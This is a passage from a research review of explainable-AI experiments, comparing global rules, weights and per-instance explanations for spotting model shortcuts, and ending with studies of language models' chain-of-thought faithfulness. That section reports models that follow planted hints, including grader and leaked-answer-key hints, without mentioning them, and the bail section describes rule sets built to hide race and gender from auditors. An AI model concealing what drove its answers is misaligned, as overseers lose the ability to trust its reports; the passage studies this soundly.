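Predicting the model comes closer, but people can do it well whether or not they would object to the feature the model uses. They got high Utility scores on the wolves by learning to look for snow, and on the leaves by picking up cues such as edges and veins, which may well be genuine features.

The score also gives little weight to rare shortcuts. If a tag appears in 1% of X-rays, a person who understands everything about the model except the tag loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. The husky and wolf task avoids this problem by using a shortcut that affects every image, so it provides little evidence about the rare cues that an inspector is most likely to miss.

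The experiment also differs from a real inspection because the model is deliberately made wrong half the time. This prevents people from succeeding just by naming the animal, but it also means that many of the training images show wolves on grass or huskies in snow, which reveal the shortcut. Ordinary test data would contain few such images. Someone who wrongly believed that the model recognised wolves would therefore predict its output on that data almost perfectly, and a heatmap could correct the belief without raising their score. Utility could then understate the value of an explanation. It can also overstate that value when people learn a rule and see no fault in it.

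Asking people to name the features, as in the experiments with Peeky and Stretchy, avoids part of this problem because an accurate guess about the output is not enough. But the questions listed the five candidate attributes, so participants only had to check each one and did not have to think of the shortcut themselves. They also did not have to say which relevant attributes the model should not use. Sixt and colleagues considered asking whether the model was fit for deployment, but people in their pilot studies approved a model even when they knew it was biased.

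## Experiments with text and tables: global weights and rules against single-case explanations

Global explanations are more likely to help people with text and tables than with images, because the features already have names. People can read a list of words that lead a model to label a hotel review as fake, or a rule about a borrower's credit history, whereas a concept taken from an image model may be hard to recognise. Experiments with text and tables have compared descriptions of a whole model with explanations of single predictions. Most of them measure how well people understand a model or how readily they follow it, not whether they find a shortcut.

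### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit hotel reviews so that two models would change their classification of each review as genuine or fake. One model was linear, so it adds up a fixed weight for each word. The other was BERT, a neural network whose response to a word depends on the words around it. The linear model classified 87.8% of reviews correctly, and BERT 89.8%. People classify only about 60% correctly, so participants could not predict the models' outputs just by judging the reviews themselves.

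The 173 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and worked in seven groups of 25, one of which lost two people. Each participant received 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that verdict. The model's confidence updated as they typed. They could not change the guest's experience. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent a rude receptionist. In training, most groups also saw the important words highlighted. The test reviews showed the model's confidence but no highlights.

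A participant can edit a review successfully by knowing just one feature the model relies on, while guessing the model's verdict requires knowing how dozens of words combine. Editing also rewards knowledge of a rare cue more than guessing does, because a participant can type the word into any review. However, some edits succeed by trial and error, and a successful edit doesn't show that the participant objects to the cue.

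For the linear model, the highlights showed the model's own weights. For BERT, two groups saw per-instance highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients, and two more saw highlights from a linear surrogate. The team trained the surrogate on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One of the two surrogate groups also had a list of the 20 strongest words for each predicted class. The table gives the results on the test reviews.

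| Model and training explanation | Verdicts flipped | Fall in confidence (points) | Difference from no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 15.0% | 5.9 | – |
| Linear model, its weights | 16.0% | 8.9 | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT, none | 12.4% | 9.2 | – |
| BERT, LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
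| BERT, surrogate's weights | 21.3% | 14.9 | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT, surrogate's weights and word list | 31.6% | 23.6 | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

The last column shows the fall in confidence. Only the group with the word list did clearly better than people without explanations. The evidence for a gain from the linear model is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The gain is described in the text as significant at the 5% level, but it is marked in the table of effects only at the 10% level, and the interval includes zero. The weights helped a lot while people could see them, raising the share of flipped verdicts in training from 8.2% to 36.7%, but little of that gain carried over to the test.

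People who saw LIME highlights made 49% of their word substitutions on the most highlighted fifth of the words, a larger share than in any other group, so inattention doesn't explain why LIME failed. Edits to those words changed BERT's output less than edits to words that Integrated Gradients or the surrogate had highlighted.

The surrogate's highlights are partly global even on a single review, because each word has the same weight in every review. A participant who reads 20 reviews therefore sees parts of one fixed list, whereas a word's LIME score can change from one review to the next. The word list shows the strongest entries together, including words that the current review does not contain. Participants editing a review can therefore use the list to find words to add, while highlights can only help them choose words to remove. About 18% of the insertions in the test reviews contained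 a word from the list.

Arora and colleagues did not test the difference between the two surrogate groups, but the 95% intervals for the fall in confidence do not overlap (11.6 to 18.4 points without the list, 19.7 to 27.6 with it), so adding the list probably helped. It is less clear whether the surrogate was necessary, because no group saw a list compiled from LIME or Integrated Gradients scores, which might have worked just as well.

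None of the explanations made people better at guessing the verdict, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 61% in all seven groups. Judged by guessing accuracy alone, the word list would have seemed useless. But nobody asked the participants whether the model ought to use these words, which is hard to decide for fake reviews, as the earlier example of "Chicago" showed.

### Weights against rules

A word list is a simplified set of weights. Rules are the other common global format for named features, and earlier comparisons of the two had mixed results. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared them again in *Rules or Weights?* with 340 people, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. The participants studied a neural network that graded wine or classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's height. They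 saw a linear surrogate's weights, a small decision tree, or a random mixture of the two. Each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the study.

Participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases, they had to change one attribute so that the output would flip.

People who could see the tree predicted the output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were correct 63.9% of the time for both. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. For wine, they were correct 72.3% of the time from memory, more often than the tree group. For mushrooms, where the attributes combine in less linear ways, they were correct 65.6% of the time with the weights in view, less often than the tree group with the tree in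 view.

Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Many who saw weights ignored the numbers and remembered only the direction of each attribute's effect. Those who saw a tree had to remember a series of attributes and cut-off values, and a single wrong cut-off sent them down the wrong branch. An inspector can consult the rules as she works, so the results with the explanation in view are more relevant to her, and the tree did well in those. Someone who has to monitor a model in daily use without looking anything up may be better off with weights.

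Flipping the output was much harder. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. To find out why, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of human reasoning to the answers. In its simulations, changes that went well past the surrogate's cut-off worked more often than changes that only just crossed it, which the researchers take as a sign that the surrogates' boundaries differ substantially from the network's. A surrogate that agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases could therefore still be wrong about altered ones. Li's theorem describes this weakness, which affects anyone who uses a global summary to predict what a model will do with different data.

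The experiment compared two global formats and had no group that saw per-instance explanations. It also tested only understanding, because the network had no planted shortcut and participants never judged whether an attribute was sensible to use.

### Following a model's advice on loans and job applicants

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, used data from two of their earlier experiments to compare explanations of single predictions with what they call model-centric explanations. In one experiment, 146 people decided whether to approve loans, and in the other, 96 people screened job applicants. Everyone saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the recommendation, in the style of SHAP, while others saw model-centric rules or summaries.

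The label "model-centric" meant global rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour in the job-applicant task, but per-instance Anchors rules in the loan task. Therefore only the job-applicant experiment, the smaller of the two, compared global explanations with per-instance ones, and the analysis pools the two experiments.

When the model was right, people made these shares of correct decisions, calculated from the published regression:

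| Explanation | Model's confidence low | Model's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | 49% | 73% |
| Feature scores for the single case | 59% | 81% |

The displayed confidence mattered far more than the type of explanation. High confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision, while feature scores multiplied them by about 1.5. But when the model is right, deciding correctly is the same as agreeing with it. The advantage of feature scores in the table could therefore come from better judgement or from greater willingness to agree, and only cases where the model is wrong can show which.

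Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and had low confidence. The effect of the explanation depended on the person's "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with a low need for cognition copied the wrong recommendation less often if they saw feature scores rather than model-centric explanations, while people with a high need for cognition copied it more often. The interaction is only just significant (p = 0.041), and the copying rates in the text don't match the regression table, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. One possible reason for the interaction is that people who enjoy thinking can talk themselves into a bad recommendation when they have more information to reason about.

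The analysis left out mistakes that the model made with high confidence. Those mistakes are the important ones for studying shortcuts, because a model that relies on a hospital tag may be very confident whenever the tag is present. If people rely on the confidence figure as heavily as the table suggests, such a model could be especially likely to mislead them. The study measured reliance on the model's advice, but it didn't test this possibility and had no planted shortcut.

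### From sixteen loans to a theory of the model

Per-instance (local) explanations are more detailed than global ones. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) points out that a global explanation may name the important features, but a local one also shows how a particular value affects a particular prediction. But readers of local explanations must infer the broader pattern from individual examples, and they can do this badly without realising it.

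In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants played private lenders and studied a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its SHAP score. Participants could load 16 new requests as often as they liked, or make up a borrower and see the model's prediction. A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and 107 others completed it online by themselves.

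The participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they also knew the effect of each value and how features interacted.

| Point at which participants rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
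| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's output for six borrowers and, in two more questions, picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Participants with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and those online answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. They had learned something but greatly overestimated how much.

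Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the false picture came from. They scanned the colours for patterns that always held. When a case broke a pattern, they made up an explanation for it, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that a feature must always push the risk in one direction, so that if having two dependents raised it, having one could not lower it. They all realised that features interact, but often misjudged how much, and several found it hard to tell when an exception justified its own rule.

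An inspector who works like this might mistake three coincidences for a shortcut and report it, or she might settle on a sensible story about credit history and stop looking before she reaches the rare case that contradicts it. The online participants spent less than four minutes exploring.

These results are more about overconfidence than about per-instance explanations. The people online rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 after they saw the SHAP scores. Most of the later drop came when they saw their marks, and a bad mark would probably lower anyone's rating. No group received a global explanation, so Chromik and colleagues don't show that a rule list would have prevented the illusion. A short list might even strengthen the illusion, because the list looks complete.

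### Expecting the model to be right

People also bring their own expectations to explanations in any format. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge a statement by whether it seems true instead of whether it follows from the evidence. Someone with this bias would accept an explanation too easily if it cites the features they would have used themselves.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how belief bias affects experiments on explanations. Their models answered questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. One model was good, but they had trained another to follow the silly rule of returning the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs. In the first experiment, 123 people tried to predict which words a model would pick, and saw the model's real answer after each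 attempt.

| Silly model, ordinary passages | Matched the model's answer | Matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 58% | 22% |
| Gradient highlights | 69% | 6% |

Without explanations, people kept giving the right answer even after repeated feedback that the model did something else. These figures exclude each person's first 15 questions, so people had had time to learn the rule, which was simple and applied to every question. Their failure to learn it is strong evidence that examples and predictions alone may not reveal a shortcut, even a common one.

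The per-instance highlights greatly improved people's predictions, so single-case explanations can overcome people's expectations. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the highlights stayed on the passage while people made their predictions. They showed which words had most influenced the answer, so a participant could read off the answer without discovering the rule. Arora and colleagues removed the highlights from their test for this reason.

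People's expectations still had an effect when highlights were present. Another condition used passages with an added sentence that misleads models but not people. With gradient highlights, people matched the good model's answer 49% of the time and the correct answer 60% of the time, so they were still partly answering the question themselves.

In a second experiment, 48 people used the models' highlights to choose the better of two models. They chose the good model over the silly one 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When a mediocre model replaced the silly one, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients but only 52%, about chance, with Integrated Gradients. The mediocre model was far less accurate than the good one, but it made roughly the kinds of choices people expect.

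This result bears on every study in which people reject an absurd model. González and colleagues argue that such comparisons are easy because participants can rely on what they already believe, and that the ranking of explanation methods can change when they cannot. A model that uses snow to recognise wolves contradicts what people expect, but one that uses chest drains to diagnose a collapsed lung may not, so success in detecting the first problem is weak evidence that people would detect the second.

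### Rules that leave out race and gender

A global explanation can also be deliberately misleading. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built rule sets that closely matched a model's predictions but hid the features it used. Their example was bail decisions, in which a judge has to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. One of its rules classified an African American man who did not pay rent as "risky". Because the model was itself a set of rules, the researchers could show it to some participants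 as it was and test whether people who understood it would trust it.

Other participants saw one of three rule sets that imitated the model. All 41 students, about ten in each condition, said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
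| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the desirable pair only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The imitations matched the model almost equally well by the usual measure, so faithfulness cannot explain the gap between 10% and 88%. The gap depended on whether the rules mentioned race and gender, as the students' written reasons confirm. The warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

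Such rule sets exist because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a limit on how much agreement the concealment has to cost. Let e be the share of cases on which the best honest explanation disagrees with the model. Let r be the share on which the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the real one, and a the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the explanation. Then there is an explanation without the forbidden features whose disagreement with the real model is at most

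e + 2r + a

If e is 2%, r is 1% and a is zero, the concealing explanation disagrees with the model on at most 4% of cases. Most readers would accept a summary that agrees with the model on 96% of cases. If the other features completely determine race and gender, r is zero and the concealment may not reduce fidelity at all.

Rules can mislead people without anyone intending it. When several rule sets fit a model about equally well, a program that searches for short, faithful rules may return one that omits the feature people would object to. Per-instance explanations are not a safe alternative if the supplier is dishonest, because they are hard to audit. Asking directly about the feature may help. Six more students could ask for explanations organised by race or gender, and only one of them would have deployed the model. However, that group is very small, and the students already knew which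 features to ask about, as they would with a known shortcut.

### Tested and untested advantages of global formats

The bail experiment was meant to show how rules can mislead, but it is also some of the clearest evidence that they can work. Participants who saw race and gender in the rules nearly always rejected the model, while most of those who saw similar rules without them approved it. This suggests that people act on an objectionable feature when a global explanation names it, at least if they have recently said they object to it. A general suspicion of models with explanations can't account for the difference, because both groups saw rules. However, race and gender are much easier to object to than an unfamiliar medical cue. The experiment also had no group that saw per-instance explanations, so heatmaps or SHAP scores that highlighted race might have worked just as well.

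The hotel-review experiment provides the missing comparison between global and single-case explanations, but it tested a different skill. People given a surrogate model's word list along with per-instance highlights learned more about what changes BERT's predictions than people given only the highlights. However, the list also gave them more information overall.

The claim that global formats help people discover a shortcut they do not suspect, especially a rare one, is an inference from these results, from the low odds that a small sample of cases will include a rare cue, and from the trouble Chromik's participants had generalising. A direct test would plant a cue in about 1% of loan applications and randomly assign people to read either an automatically extracted rule list or SHAP scores for 20 applications. They would then decide whether to deploy the model, with a sound model for comparison.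 The program would have to find the rule by itself, because if the researchers wrote the cue into the list, the study would test only whether people can read it there.

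## Explanations that language models write themselves

Word lists and rules come from software that analyses a model. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, and most users now see explanations in this form. The explanation may be a short rationale beside the answer or a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which the model generates before it answers.

A language model generates its explanation one word at a time, just as it generates its answer. SHAP has to score every feature, even if the scores mislead, whereas a written explanation can omit the cue that drove the answer. A reasoning trace can at least influence the answer because the model writes it first, while a rationale written afterwards can't.

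In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet the standards of the subject, such as logic. Completeness matters most to someone looking for a shortcut, because a trace can omit the hospital tag even when every step in it is correct.

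Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. Many researchers still rely on models' accounts of their own reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought made a central claim that depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35.

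### Cues that the text leaves out

Suppose a prompt begins with solved multiple-choice questions whose options have been reordered so that the right answer is always B. The model then gets a new question whose right answer is A, but it answers B and writes a plausible argument that doesn't mention the pattern. Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured letter, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

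*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to produce long traces. The test added one of six kinds of hint to a question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, as Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*, so a detailed trace may still be incomplete.

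Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. The traces mentioned the hint's influence in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint in the prompt | Answers changed (of 5,976) | Traces that mention its influence |
|---|---|---|
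| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest figure may partly reflect chance. The hint about an earlier conversation changed few answers, so a larger share of its cases would be answers that changed for other reasons and happened to match the hint.

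These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its 2025 figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. The counting method also matters. For the professor hint, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. The two counts can differ because a trace can name the professor and then argue as if the professor's opinion had played no part.

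Users who see only the final answer, and not the reasoning trace, will usually miss the cue. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though a short answer would leave out most of a long trace anyway.

### Cues that arrive indirectly

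The hints in these tests are plain sentences, which makes them easy for a model to mention. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used less obvious cues on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model advised on a county vote about resettling refugees, and the cue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It arrived in the user's message or through a tool, a program that the model calls to fetch information.

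The team counted a trace as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking for a mention. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those with an open trace, then

hidden influence = F × (1 − V)

For all 15 models, V was lower for raw material than for summaries, and lower when the cue came through a tool. Hidden influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues on every model. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four.

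The result suggests that models may mention a shortcut learned in training even less often than a planted hint, though none of these experiments tests learned shortcuts directly. A sentence naming the professor's answer states the link between cue and answer in the prompt, so the model can repeat it. A model that has learned to connect a writing style with a label has no such sentence to repeat.

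There may also be no single step where the cue enters the reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines traces that reach a planted wrong answer without naming the cue. It draws on an earlier account in which the cue slightly biases many small decisions. If that account is right, a reader could check each sentence and find nothing obviously wrong.

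*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to using hint tests as a general measure of faithfulness, since no readable text could list every influence on an answer. But someone looking for a shortcut needs the trace to mention that particular influence, so a faithful trace that omits it is little help to them.

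### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Most studies of how people use these explanations ask whether they can spot wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The team measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

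| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 points more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers equally often. False trust was highest with no explanation. These results don't support the conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Palod and colleagues also conclude this about one-sided arguments, and there the results fit better, since one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. False trust was lowest when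 people saw arguments for and against, but each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged correctly only 55.8% of the time, so a clear trace was weak evidence that the answer was right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly, so a confusing trace was some warning that the answer was wrong.

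In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied a language model's rationales while keeping its answers fixed. Their 68 participants each checked six factual claims with the model's help. Half the rationales contained a planted flaw. For example, one began by placing Miami in California, even though the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

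Participants accepted the answer 94% of the time when the rationale was sound and 86% when it was flawed. They accepted it 96% of the time when the closing sentence was confident and 84% when it expressed doubt. The closing sentence therefore changed acceptance more than a factual error in the reasoning did (12 points versus 8). Accepting the answer despite the flaw was often sensible, because many people already know facts such as where Miami is. But someone checking a model for spurious correlations needs to object to bad reasons even when the answer is correct, and few participants had cause to do that here.

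The layout of the reasoning can also affect how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning traces in six formats, some with a single planted error. People preferred explicit plans and problems broken into parts, but plain step-by-step traces were better at helping them find the errors. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces.

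Even a perfect check of a model's reasoning might not show whether its answer is right on data unlike its training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics using only valid reasoning traces. On problems like those in training, valid traces and correct answers nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which needed longer reasoning than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces.

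### From wrong answers to shortcuts

Finding a shortcut is a different task from rejecting wrong answers, because the answers are right while the shortcut works. A person has to work out what caused a right answer and recognize that it was a bad reason.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning trace affect later ones. They deleted sentences one at a time and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. Then they asked 80 people which of four candidate sentences had affected the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of questions.

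The test may be harsher than it sounds. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that remark, the model began the next sentence differently, but it could still have solved the problem in the same way. People who ignored the remark were wrong about what shaped the wording, but they may have been right about what led to the answer.

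No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to find a planted shortcut using written explanations. The closest work is *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025), which studies words, such as "Chicago", that helped a classifier detect fake hotel reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang gave language models 30 of these words and asked what patterns might explain them. One suggestion was that fake reviews favour prominent place and brand names. A classifier that used the suggested patterns did better on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles than one that used the words themselves, so part of what looked like a shortcut carries over to other cities.

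A language model can help an inspector see that an odd cue is partly genuine, but it could probably also supply a fluent justification for a spurious one. Qu and colleagues treated each suggestion as a guess and tested it on data. They also interviewed people about the explanations, but didn't measure whether anyone could tell a good cue from a bad one.

### Reading many explanations

An omission rate of 75% sounds hopeless for someone reading one trace, but it still leaves a mention in every fourth. Suppose a cue drives the answer for a share p of the inputs, and the trace mentions it with probability m when it does. The earlier sampling formula then gives the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the cue as

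1 − (1 − pm)ᵏ

If m is 25% and the cue affects half the inputs, 20 traces have a 93% chance of including at least one mention of the cue. If the cue affects 1% of inputs, the chance is 5%. An inspector who suspects the cue and reads only traces from affected inputs needs 11 traces for a 95% chance of seeing a mention. The formula assumes that omissions are independent, so it fails for a cue that the model never mentions.

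Users can also ask a model about a cue they suspect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), explanations mentioned a hint about the user's preferred answer 43.6% of the time, but when models were asked afterwards whether they had seen the hint, they answered yes 89.1% of the time. A yes doesn't establish that the hint changed the answer, and a leading question may make a yes more likely.

Software can pool the explanations so that nobody has to remember them all. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studied a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. It collected written explanations of 50 comparisons, filtered them using tests on altered answers, and identified six superficial preferences, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training examples and propose suspicious patterns, each with a small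 program that checks whether a text contains it. The resulting list of written explanations works like a set of global rules.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments on the prompt. Its system collects 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes a cause and edits the prompt to test it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number because it relied on the names of the code's two inputs instead of the arithmetic. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

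An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Another language model investigates, so the result doesn't show that people could find the same causes by reading. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the system on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning trace available. They also expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong, and use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

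## Expert reviews of a model's rules and features

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a fixed weight. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

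Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they also knew why the rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The neural networks had learned from similar records and had presumably picked up the same pattern, perhaps along with others that nobody could see. The researchers therefore judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

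The rule accurately summarized the records. But the records show how often asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how often they would die at home. Hospitals that acted on the model's predictions would cause a distribution shift, because asthma would no longer predict survival. Testing the model on another hospital's records would probably not have exposed the fault, since doctors there would also have treated asthmatic patients aggressively.

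The doctors needed medical knowledge to object to this rule, because the problem was the direction of the effect. A reader who checked only whether the model used relevant information would have accepted the rule, since asthma is obviously relevant to a lung infection.

The case shows that experts can find a serious fault by reading a rule, even when nobody planted the fault. It doesn't show how often they do, because people retell it for the doctors' success, and nobody knows how many bad rules other experts have read and accepted. There was also no comparison group of doctors who saw explanations of predictions for single patients. A score showing that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk might have alarmed such doctors just as much, if they had looked at a patient with asthma.

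### A source tag on photographs of horses

For images, software can sort heatmaps into groups, which gives the reader a kind of global explanation. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used both single and grouped heatmaps to examine two image classifiers. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Both classifiers had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and recognised horses very well.

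The heatmaps for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Those for the other, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the picture's source. When the team cut the tag out of the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction weakened greatly, while the neural network's stayed almost unchanged. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

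With a tag on a fifth of the horse photographs, 20 random heatmaps of horses have a 99% chance of including at least one, so it isn't surprising that single heatmaps were enough. To examine a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, links the heatmaps that resemble each other, and divides them into groups where the links are weakest. A person then looks at each group and works out what its heatmaps have in common. For horses, the method found four groups:

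- a horse and rider
- a source tag on an upright photograph
- a source tag on a wide photograph
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The team already knew about the tag, so this shows only that the method can recover a known shortcut. The result for aeroplanes is more informative because it revealed a shortcut the team had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. SpRAy showed that the aeroplane heatmaps fell into unusually distinct groups, which led the team to the padding. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

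This is close to a comparison of formats, because the same researchers missed a shortcut in single heatmaps and found it when software grouped them. But it involves only one shortcut, and they looked at the groups second, after they had gained experience with the model. It does suggest that people can look at the evidence for a shortcut and miss it. A highlighted strip at the edge of the image is easier to dismiss as noise in one picture than in a whole group.

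### How DISCO extracts rules from a text classifier

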